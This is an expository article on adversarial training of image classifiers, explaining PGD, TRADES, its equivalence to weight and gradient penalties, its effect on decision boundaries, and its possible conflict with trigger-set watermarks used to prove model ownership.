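# Adversarial training as a regulariser and its effects on clean accuracy and out-of-distribution data

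## What adversarial training is, and how unusual data can prove ownership

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to deliberately altered copies of its training data. An attack algorithm searches for the small change to each input that most increases the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered input. Engineers use the method mainly to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a model misclassify them. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) write in *SORA* that it remains a leading defence.

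Adversarial training smooths the model around its training points and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. It also changes how the model handles inputs unrelated to its task, which can matter for proving ownership. Some owners also train their model on a small, secret set of oddly labelled examples so that they can recognise a stolen copy. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, argued that adversarial training and this kind of marking may interfere with each other.

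### Classifiers, losses and perturbation budgets

An image classifier is a function f with adjustable parameters θ. It takes an image x, represented as a list of numbers, and returns a probability for each class. It predicts the class with the highest probability. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for experiments, holds 60,000 colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers.

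Training also needs a loss L, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small. It takes a small batch of examples, computes how the loss changes with each parameter, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch.

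A network with a low average loss can still make unstable predictions. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network in the ordinary way to read handwritten digits, and it got 99.2% of its test images right. Under a simple attack that could shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, it got 6.4% right.

Any defence needs a limit on the attacker, since someone free to swap the whole picture could always change the answer. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change allowed to an input, measured in a stated norm. All the inputs within the budget form a "ball" around x. Two kinds of ball are common:

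- **The ℓ∞ ball.** No single number in the list may change by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, each colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may move up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of its range. All 3,072 values may move at once.
- **The ℓ2 ball.** The straight-line distance between the two images, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, may not exceed ε. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a typical budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker could spend all of it on one value and move that value by half its range, or spread it evenly and move every value by a little over two levels in 255.

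A budget must therefore be stated with its norm. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by the full eight levels, the new image lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, but its ℓ2 distance from the original is about 1.7, far outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed a robustness benchmark in which both budgets are standard for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 is standard for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

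### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, and most later work uses their form:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label of x, δ is a change to the image, S is the set of changes that the budget allows, and E is the mean over the data (in practice, over the training set). The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change to a given image that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem of finding the parameters that make these worst-case losses lowest on average.

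This form is attractive because it covers attacks nobody has invented yet. If the highest loss in the ball around x is small, no allowed change can fool the model at x, whatever method produced it. But the highest loss is hard to find, because a deep network's loss is a very irregular function of the input, with many separate peaks inside each ball. Training therefore has to use an approximation.

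The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). For one training image and an ℓ∞ budget, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around x.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives, for every colour value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus, and move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
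4. If a value has left the range from x − ε to x + ε, put it back at the nearest end of the range. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Compute the loss at the final point, with the original label, and use it to update the parameters as in ordinary training.

In symbols, one pass through steps 2 to 4 is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ), where Π is the projection. For example, a colour value of 100 with a budget of eight levels may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the loss rises with brightness, a first step of two takes it to 107. The second step would take it to 109, so the projection brings it back down to 108.

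For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of eight levels and seven steps of two levels each. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) kept the budget and step size but used ten steps. The range for each value is 16 levels wide, so ten steps are enough to cross it and seven fall two levels short.

To test whether PGD comes close to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached lay far apart but had very similar heights, with no extreme outliers. Isolated higher peaks could still exist, but gradient-based methods seem unlikely to find them. Step 6 also has a theoretical gap. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, guarantees that the gradient at the exact worst point is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss, but only for smooth functions.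 Common networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds the worst point only approximately. The evidence that the procedure works anyway comes from experiments, in which the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every step of the attack needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) estimate that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training. A faster variant, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one large step of size ε, but it can fail abruptly. Teymourian and colleagues describe how, within a few passes over the data, accuracy against PGD can fall to almost zero while accuracy against the one-step attack rises, sometimes above the accuracy on unaltered images. The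 model has then fitted the particular points that the one-step attack produces and left the rest of the ball unprotected.

### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues also proposed the best-known alternative objective, TRADES. They began by splitting a model's error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong before anyone touches them. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. The two add up to the robust error, and TRADES has a term for each. In the notation of Dong and colleagues, the objective is:

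min over θ of the mean of { L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the ball of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) }

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A higher weight β favours robustness over accuracy on unaltered images, and a common setting is 6. The inner search again uses PGD, this time to find the point where the prediction differs most from the prediction at x. The search has to start slightly away from x because at x the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

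Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed images, teaching the model to predict the label y for each one. TRADES uses the label only for the clean image, and its KL term trains the model to make the same prediction for the perturbed image as for the clean one. Suppose a model gives an unclear photograph labelled "cat" a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog. Plain adversarial training pushes the prediction for the perturbed copy towards 100% cat. In TRADES, the KL term is already zero if every perturbed copy also gets 60% cat and 40% dog, and only the loss on the clean photograph still pushes the model towards "cat". Because the KL term doesn't use the label, developers can also compute it on unlabelled images.

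### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and regularisation

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed test data. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test data perturbed by a particular attack within a particular budget, and researchers have to state both because the figure depends on them. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At the same budget of eight levels, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Weak attacks make a model look more robust than it is, so many researchers now report results against AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks with no settings to tune.

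A regulariser is anything in training that favours simpler or smoother functions over a closer fit to the data. Examples include weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Regularisers are useful because large networks have far more parameters than their task requires and can fit almost anything, including labels that make no sense. Memorisation means fitting an example's label although nothing else in the training data supports it. Developers usually want less memorisation, but an owner who wants to mark a model depends on it.

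### Planting odd examples in a model

Training a good model takes data, computing power and expertise, but copying one is easy, so a company that sells a model may worry that a customer will share or resell it. The copy behaves exactly like the original, but a thief can retrain it slightly so that its parameters no longer match. The owner therefore needs a mark that can be detected in the model's answers.

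One solution uses out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning inputs unlike those the main task draws from. For example, the owner of a classifier that sorts pictures of animals could add 100 photographs of traffic signs to its training data, each with a random animal label, such as "frog" for a stop sign or "horse" for a speed limit. No animal label is correct for a traffic sign, but the classifier must still output one. The random labels do customers little harm because they do not send traffic signs to an animal classifier. A model that was not trained on these labels would label that stop sign "frog" only by chance.

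The secret pictures and their labels form a trigger set. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) built one from 100 abstract images, each given a random class label such as "automobile". They added two of these images to every training batch. The CIFAR-10 model trained this way gave the planted label for all 100 images, and its clean accuracy was 93.8%, against 93.4% for a model trained without the trigger set. The model trained without it matched 7% of the planted labels, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

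To check a suspect model, the owner only has to send it the trigger images and count the matches. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, give the probability that an unrelated model passes by luck. For a trigger set of size n, a task with m classes and a tolerated share e of wrong answers, it is:

P = Σ (from i = 0 to ⌊e·n⌋) of C(n, i) · ((m − 1)/m)ⁱ · (1/m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

With 100 traffic signs and ten classes, an unrelated model should match about ten labels. The probability that it matches 50 or more is below one in 10²³, so the check still works if the thief's copy has lost half of the planted labels. The calculation holds only if the owner fixed the trigger set in advance. Otherwise, anyone could query a finished model, write down some of its mistakes and present them as a secret mark. Adi et al. and Szyller et al. therefore both have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to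 the trigger set beforehand, which proves that it existed without revealing it.

Papers on this subject use "embed" in two unrelated ways, and *DAWN* uses both. Owners embed a trigger set when they make a model learn it. Many researchers also use "embedding" for the intermediate vector that a network computes for an input. Calling that vector a "representation" avoids confusion and leaves "embed" for planted data.

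### The claim of a conflict

A planted traffic sign creates a small region of input space where the model gives a different label than it gives to the surrounding inputs. Szyller and Asokan call this region a pocket, and they expected pockets to conflict with adversarial training. They wrote that adversarial training "provides a strong regularising property to the model", which typically lowers clean accuracy "for non-trivial values of γ", where γ is the perturbation budget. They put no number on "non-trivial", but their CIFAR-10 experiments used 10/255. In Bunzel's comparison of robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the dataset and budget.

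They therefore suspected that the regularisation would "harm the embedding" of the trigger set, because regularisers discount isolated labels as noise and a trigger set consists entirely of such labels. They also thought that the trigger set could weaken the protection that adversarial training provides, because pockets of OOD data with random labels might make adversarial examples easier to find.

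## Why training on worst-case inputs acts as a regulariser

Szyller and Asokan base their prediction on the premise that adversarial training is a strong regulariser. It regularises a linear classifier because training on the worst perturbation is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the weights built into the loss. For deep networks the equivalence is only approximate, and the penalty is on how steeply the loss changes around each training point.

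### A linear classifier under attack

A linear classifier for two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, computes the score w · x + b for an input x, where w holds one weight for each input value and b is a constant. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative, so the signed score, y(w · x + b), is positive whenever the prediction is right.

Suppose an attacker may change each input value by at most ε. A change δ moves the signed score by y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …), and the attacker can choose each term separately. The most harmful choice for value i is to move it by the full ε, down if y·wᵢ is positive and up if it is negative. That lowers the signed score by ε|wᵢ|. Adding up the terms gives the worst case:

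min over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y(w · (x + δ) + b) = y(w · x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 input values and weights of magnitude 0.01, ‖w‖₁ is 30.72. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, the score falls by about 0.96. Each input value contributes only about 0.0003 to that fall, but the contributions all have the same sign, so they add up. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, the probability of the correct class drops from 70% to 47%, and the prediction flips.

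*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) demonstrated the effect on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on unaltered digits to 99% when every pixel's value could change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the budget limits δ to size ε in some norm ‖·‖, the worst-case δ lowers the score by ε times the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖_* and defined as the largest value of w · v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. In the example, ‖w‖₂ is 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can lower the score by about 0.28. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proved that the dual norm gives the worst case for any convex loss of a linear score.

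### The difference from weight decay

The logistic loss of an example with signed score m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Adversarial training puts the lowered score into this formula and minimises

mean of log( 1 + exp( ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b) ) )

Weight decay with an ℓ1 penalty minimises something that looks similar:

mean of log( 1 + exp( −y(w · x + b) ) ) + λ‖w‖₁

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the position of the penalty matters. Weight decay adds it outside the loss, where it pushes the weights towards zero with the same force λ however well the model is doing. Adversarial training puts it inside the loss, where the push from each example is ε(1 − p), and p is the probability that the model gives the correct class under attack. The push is ε/2 at p = 50% and ε/100 at p = 99%, so an example that the model classifies confidently even under attack contributes almost nothing. *Adversarial Training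 Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes adversarial training geometrically as shifting the data relative to the loss, and weight decay as rescaling the loss.

With equal coefficients, weight decay penalises a network much more heavily than adversarial training does. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on handwritten digits by training a deep network adversarially with ε = 0.25. When they instead applied an ℓ1 penalty to the first layer, a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let it train but gave no benefit. Part of the reason is that a network with ten outputs has a separate weight vector for each, and weight decay penalises them all as if one perturbation could have its maximum effect on every output at once, which is usually impossible.

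The penalty fades only if the model can classify confidently under attack. If the model is too simple to do that, the penalty remains and adversarial training worsens the underfitting.

The penalty can affect the final solution even when its effect on the weight updates vanishes during training. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied linear classifiers on data that some linear classifier can separate even under attack. On such data, the weights keep growing during training, while the loss approaches zero and the penalty's effect on the updates vanishes. They proved that the weights still converge in direction to the classifier with the largest worst-case margin, whereas ordinary training converges to the direction with the largest margin on the unaltered data. Their result holds for any constant step size, while earlier proofs required step sizes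 exponentially small in the number of inputs.

Their paper shows the difference with two points, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both in class +1, and an attack budget of ¼. The ordinary maximum-margin classifier gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second. Under attack, the second coordinate of the first point can fall to zero, and the best worst-case classifier gives that coordinate no weight at all. Adversarial training thus removes a coordinate that was informative but that an attacker could erase. It approaches this solution very slowly, with the remaining difference in direction shrinking like ln ln t / ln t after t steps.

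### Linear regression and the square-root lasso

Linear regression predicts a number instead of a class. For weights β, a budget δ and the squared error, Ribeiro and colleagues showed that adversarial training minimises

mean of ( |y − x · β| + δ‖β‖_* )²

Multiplying out the square gives the ordinary squared error plus two penalties, 2δ|y − x · β|·‖β‖_* and δ²‖β‖_*². With an ℓ∞ budget, the result resembles the lasso, which adds λ‖β‖₁ to the mean squared error and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. With an ℓ2 budget, it resembles ridge regression, which adds λ‖β‖₂² and shrinks all the weights. On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training gave almost indistinguishable weights as they varied the strength of each.

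A good λ for the lasso depends on how noisy the data are, which analysts rarely know in advance. In adversarial training, they can choose δ without knowing the noise level, because the first of the two penalties already grows with the size of the errors.

The square-root lasso has the same advantage. It minimises the square root of the mean squared error plus λ‖β‖₁, and it is exactly equivalent to training against a slightly different attacker. This attacker has a transport budget: the points may move by different distances, as long as the mean squared distance is at most ε. In the identity given by Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, the worst-case mean squared error is then

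( √(mean of (y − θ · x)²) + √ε · ‖θ‖_* )²

for the weights θ that minimise it. If the attacker measures distance in the ℓ∞ norm, the expression inside the outer brackets is the square-root lasso objective with λ = √ε. The paper prints the transport cost without the square, but the identity needs it. With plain distances, an attacker could cause unlimited error by moving a tiny share of the points very far. Under the squared budget, the attacker does best by moving each point in proportion to its current error, so the points that the model fits worst move farthest.

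These penalties don't necessarily stop a model from fitting wrong labels. When a linear model has more weights than training points, many weight vectors fit every label exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training selects the one with the smallest dual norm as long as the perturbation budget doesn't exceed a threshold, so the model still fits every label, including the wrong ones. Above the threshold, the model abruptly stops fitting all the labels exactly.

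A single training point shows why the jump happens. Let x have length 1 and y = 1, with an ℓ2 budget δ. The best weights lie along x, and if a is the model's prediction at x, the objective is the square of |1 − a| + δ|a|. This is smallest at a = 1 for any δ below 1 and at a = 0 for any δ above 1, so raising the budget from 0.9 to 1.1 moves the prediction from a perfect fit to zero. Ridge regression would predict 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows. The jump comes at δ = 1 because the attacker can then reduce the input to zero, leaving the model nothing to base a prediction on.

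Similar formulas exist for kernel methods, which fit curved functions by applying a linear model to a transformed version of the input. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) let the attacker perturb the transformed input and showed that the worst-case loss is the mean of (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ measures the complexity of the whole function f. This attacker is at least as strong as one limited to the corresponding changes in the input itself, so the formula is an upper bound on the loss those changes can cause. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes an earlier bound in the transformed space as often over-conservative. The norm ‖f‖ also includes roughness far from any data, outside the small balls around the training inputs that an input-space attack searches.

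### Deep networks: a penalty on the input gradient

A deep network has no single weight vector, but its loss is often close to linear in the immediate neighbourhood of an image. There the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, takes the place of w. A small change δ alters the loss by about ∇ₓL · δ, and the argument from the linear case gives

max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖_*

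Adversarial training is thus roughly ordinary training with a penalty of ε times the average dual norm of the input gradient. For an ℓ∞ budget, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) gives the general version of this approximation for transport budgets, with an error that shrinks faster than ε. When the budget limits the mean squared distance, the penalty uses the root mean square of the gradient norms instead of their average, which gives more weight to points with large gradients.

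For the logistic classifier, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient is (1 − p)‖w‖₁, where p is now the probability of the correct class before the attack, so the gradient penalty also shrinks as confidence grows. The approximation is rough at the standard budget. If p is 90% in the earlier example, the formula predicts a rise in loss of 0.096, while the true rise is 0.150. The score is linear in the input, so the whole discrepancy comes from the curvature of the logistic loss.

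Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, tested on CIFAR-10 how closely a gradient penalty approximates adversarial training. They trained copies of one network with a penalty on the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the input gradient, with one-step adversarial examples, and with PGD. With penalty strengths on a common scale, the one-step methods and their matching gradient penalties gave almost the same gradient norms, vulnerability and accuracy. All the methods, including PGD, gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. This is good evidence that the penalty reproduces most of the effect of adversarial training when perturbations are small. The test attacks moved each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255.

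Gradient penalties can also work on large photographs. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Wang, 2024) reports 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet with a gradient penalty, against 56% for three-step PGD training, using 60% as much computation. The result depended critically on the network's activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions between its layers. The penalty worked well with smooth activation functions. Its poor reputation came from networks that use ReLU, which has a kink at zero because it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

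### Where the approximation fails

The first-order formula leaves out curvature, and linear regression is the simplest case where this makes it fail. If the model fits a point exactly, the gradient of the squared error there is zero, so the formula predicts that an attack will not increase the loss. But the exact result above gives a worst-case loss of δ²‖β‖_*². *SOAR* (2020) uses a version of this example to argue for a second-order penalty.

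*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) shows how curvature reduces the size of the perturbation needed to cause an error. Suppose the loss at an image is 1 below the level at which the prediction changes, and the gradient has length 1 and points in the direction of greatest curvature, ν. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that causes an error then has length (√(1 + 2ν) − 1)/ν. This length is about 1 when there is almost no curvature, and one half when ν = 4. A model can therefore have small gradients at its training points and still be easy to fool, because the gradients can grow steeply a short distance away.

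Adversarial training also reduces this curvature. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave an ordinary CIFAR-10 network some extra training on adversarial examples, the curvature of the loss around test images fell sharply, and the gap in accuracy between weak and strong attacks narrowed. At a budget of four levels, the original network was 38.0% accurate against one-step FGSM and 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD. The retrained network scored 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear, one step along the gradient finds almost the worst point, so further steps add little.

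To test whether lower curvature causes robustness, researchers trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. At a perturbation budget of eight levels, one of these networks had a robust accuracy of 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. Reduced curvature can therefore account for most, but not all, of the gain in this network.

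The linear approximation can also break down during training, which explains the sudden collapse of one-step FGSM training that Teymourian and colleagues describe. FGSM finds the worst point in an ℓ∞ ball if the gradient is the same everywhere inside it. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a CIFAR-10 network during FGSM training with ε = 8/255. For about 22 epochs, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, the gradients at different points within the ball stopped pointing in similar directions, and accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero.

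Starting FGSM from a random point helped only up to a budget of 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented this collapse by penalising misaligned gradients within the ball. The regularising effect therefore depends on how well the attack searches the ball.

Some results hold without the small-budget approximation. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a proof that, for models trained on the absolute error, adversarial training equals ordinary training plus a "nonlocal total variation" term, which averages how far the output can move in the harmful direction within each perturbation ball. For binary classifiers, Bungert and colleagues proved that adversarial training is exactly equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the perimeter of the region assigned to a class.

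### A theorem about the whole output

The gradient of the loss is a single direction per image, but an attack can disturb all the class scores at once. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, derived a penalty that covers all of them. Let f(x) now stand for the network's logits, the raw class scores that it later converts into probabilities. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input value. Its (p, q) operator norm is the largest change in the logits, measured in the ℓq norm, that an input change of unit ℓp norm can produce under the linear approximation:

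‖J(x)‖ₚ,ᵩ = max over v with ‖v‖ₚ = 1 of ‖J(x)v‖ᵩ   (with φ standing for q)

With one output and p = ∞, this is simply ‖w‖₁, or 30.72 in the example above.

Roth and colleagues proved that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on this norm at each training point, under the following assumptions:

- **The network is exactly linear inside each ball.** A ReLU network divides the input space into cells and is linear within each cell, so the ball around x must fit inside one cell.
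- **The attack's step size tends to infinity.** Each step then discards the previous position and keeps only the newest direction.
- **The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the logits of the clean and the perturbed input.** The norms p and q must each be 1, 2 or ∞.

The proof relies on a similarity between PGD and the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. The power method multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescales the result and repeats. Each PGD step does nearly the same with the Jacobian, using one forward and one backward pass.

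Standard adversarial training breaks all three assumptions to some degree. PGD takes small steps, the usual attack maximises cross-entropy against the label, and a ball of practical size can span many cells. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) notes that PGD can follow the loss across cell borders, where a penalty based on one linear piece no longer describes the network. TRADES comes closer to the third assumption because it also compares the outputs for the clean and perturbed images. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence holds approximately if the Jacobian stays roughly constant across the ball. In their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the Jacobian stayed roughly constant out to about the perturbation budget used in training.

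They also compared the resulting models, after tuning each penalty to give the same clean accuracy as adversarial training. Penalising the Jacobian at the training points gave the same robustness as adversarial training over a range of attack strengths. A common alternative, penalising the largest stretching factor of each layer's weight matrix, barely improved robustness. This alternative limits how steep the network can be anywhere, but an ideal robust classifier is flat around the data and changes sharply in the empty regions between classes. Much of the global penalty's effect is to suppress those sharp changes.

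Roth and colleagues concluded that penalising the loss gradient does not protect well enough against iterative attacks, because a single gradient is often a poor guide to the direction of greatest stretching. Results from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and from Wang suggest the opposite. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested with small budgets and Wang relied on smooth activation functions, and both conditions make the gradient a better guide.

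### Random noise of the same size

Adding random noise to the training images also smooths a model, but far less. If every input to the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of 0.01 moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and its standard deviation is ε‖w‖₂, or about 0.017. The worst-case change was 0.96, about 55 times larger. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with image size.

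The gap in the training penalty is even larger, because the first-order effect of noise on the loss averages out to zero, leaving only a curvature term proportional to ε². If the logistic classifier assigns 90% probability to an image's correct class, this noise raises the expected loss by about 0.000014. The worst-case perturbation raises the loss by 0.150, roughly 11,000 times as much.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with random noise on handwritten digits. A network without any defence misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random changes of ±ε to each pixel gave an error of 86.2%, and training with noise spread evenly between −ε and ε gave 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%. The noise had the same limit on every pixel as the adversarial changes, so the strong regularisation comes from searching for the worst direction.

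### What "strong" can mean, and where the penalty acts

Adversarial training is a strong regulariser in the sense that its penalty is large relative to the size of the perturbation. The penalty also grows with the size of the image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in common networks at the start of training, the first-order increase in loss from a fixed change per pixel grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels a side would multiply it by eight. They saw the same growth in networks after training on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, and heavier PGD training gradually removed it.

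The smoothing can also improve generalisation, which is the usual purpose of a regulariser. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training cut a large digit network's test error on clean images from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. On photographs, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. It also affects the parameters in a way that no explicit penalty describes. Feng and Paudice measured sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. In ordinary training with a fixed step size η, sharpness rises and then hovers around 2/η. In adversarial training, across several architectures and data sets, it rose, began to oscillate and then drifted down to well below that level.

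Szyller and Asokan's argument depends on the more specific claim that the regularisation stops a model from fitting isolated labels, which the mathematics does not guarantee. The linear model with more weights than data fits every label until the budget passes a threshold, and in classification the penalty on a planted example fades once the model predicts the planted label confidently throughout the ball. Differentially private training, by contrast, directly limits the influence of every example. Adversarial training makes an isolated label harder to fit, and whether the model can still fit it depends on its capacity, the budget and the distance to examples with other labels.

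The penalty also applies only near the training inputs, because the attack searches only the balls around them. Roth and colleagues measured this by adding noise to an input and counting how many of the network's ReLU units stayed in the same state, on or off. Adversarial training made the states much more stable around CIFAR-10 test images, which means the linear cells there had grown. It had no effect around inputs drawn at random from the whole input space.

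The smoothing is weaker on new images than on training images, even when both are of the same kind. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, during training, the norm of the input gradient fell on training images but rose on test images. They suggest that, away from the training points, networks tend to return to the steep gradients they had before training.

A traffic sign planted in an animal classifier's training set lies far outside the perturbation balls around the animal photographs. If the owner uses adversarial training only for the animals and trains on the sign in the ordinary way, no term in the objective directly penalises a steep change in the model's output near the sign. Including the sign in adversarial training rewards the model for giving the planted label everywhere in the ball around it, which encourages a wider region with that label.

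## How the decision boundary changes around training points

Smoothing a classifier also moves its decision boundary. With two classes and no restriction on the classifier, adversarial training minimises the clean error plus the share of correctly classified data within ε of the boundary. The best boundary therefore avoids regions dense with data, and small pockets and wiggles near the data increase this total. In measurements on image classifiers, adversarial training flattens the boundary and moves it away from the images, but much further from some than from others.

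### The exact result for two classes

Let A be the region of input space that a classifier assigns to class 1, and Aᶜ the rest, which it assigns to class 0. Under the 0-1 loss, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. The clean risk is the average loss on unperturbed data. The adversarial risk is the average loss after an attacker has moved every input to the worst point less than ε away. As in the split behind TRADES, the two differ by the boundary error, the share of data that the classifier gets right but that lies less than ε from the boundary. Bungert and colleagues proved that this share is a kind of perimeter. They write it as ε · Per(A), where

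Per(A) = (1/ε) · [ share of data with y = 0, outside A and less than ε from A + share of data with y = 1, inside A and less than ε from Aᶜ ]

The brackets contain the correctly classified data within ε of the boundary. If the data have a smooth density and ε is small, the amount of this data is roughly ε times the density added up along the boundary. Dividing by ε leaves the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of data along it. A short boundary through a crowded region can therefore incur a larger penalty than a long one through empty space, which incurs none.

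This identity is exact, unlike the gradient penalty for deep networks. It holds for any region A, any distance measure and any data distribution, including a finite training set.

### A check on ten points

In this example, ten training points lie on a line, each carrying 10% of the data. Class 0 has points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9, and class 1 has points at 7, 8, 10, 11 and 12. The class 0 point at 9 has class 1 neighbours on both sides. Three classifiers predict class 0 to the left of 5 and class 1 to the right, except that two of them also predict class 0 in an interval around 9.

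| Classifier | Clean risk | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pocket | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Wide pocket, from 8.5 to 9.5 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Narrow pocket, from 8.9 to 9.1 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

We can check the entry for the wide pocket at ε = 0.6 against the formula. The clean risk is zero, and only the points at 8, 9 and 10 lie within 0.6 of a boundary, each at a distance of 0.5, so the formula gives 0% + 30% = 30%. A direct attack also gives 30%. The attacker can move 8 to 8.55 and 10 to 9.45, both inside the pocket, and 9 to 8.45, outside it. The nearest other point, 7, would have to move 1.5 to reach the pocket.

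At ε = 0.4, the wide pocket is the best of the three because it fits every label and leaves every point safe. At ε = 0.6, no classifier can protect both 8 and 9, because they are only 1 apart and each needs 0.6 of clear space. The lowest possible risk is then 10%, which a classifier can reach with either no pocket or a narrow one that fits the odd point but does not protect it. At ε = 1.2, even a narrow pocket is within reach of both neighbours, so only the classifier without a pocket reaches 10%.

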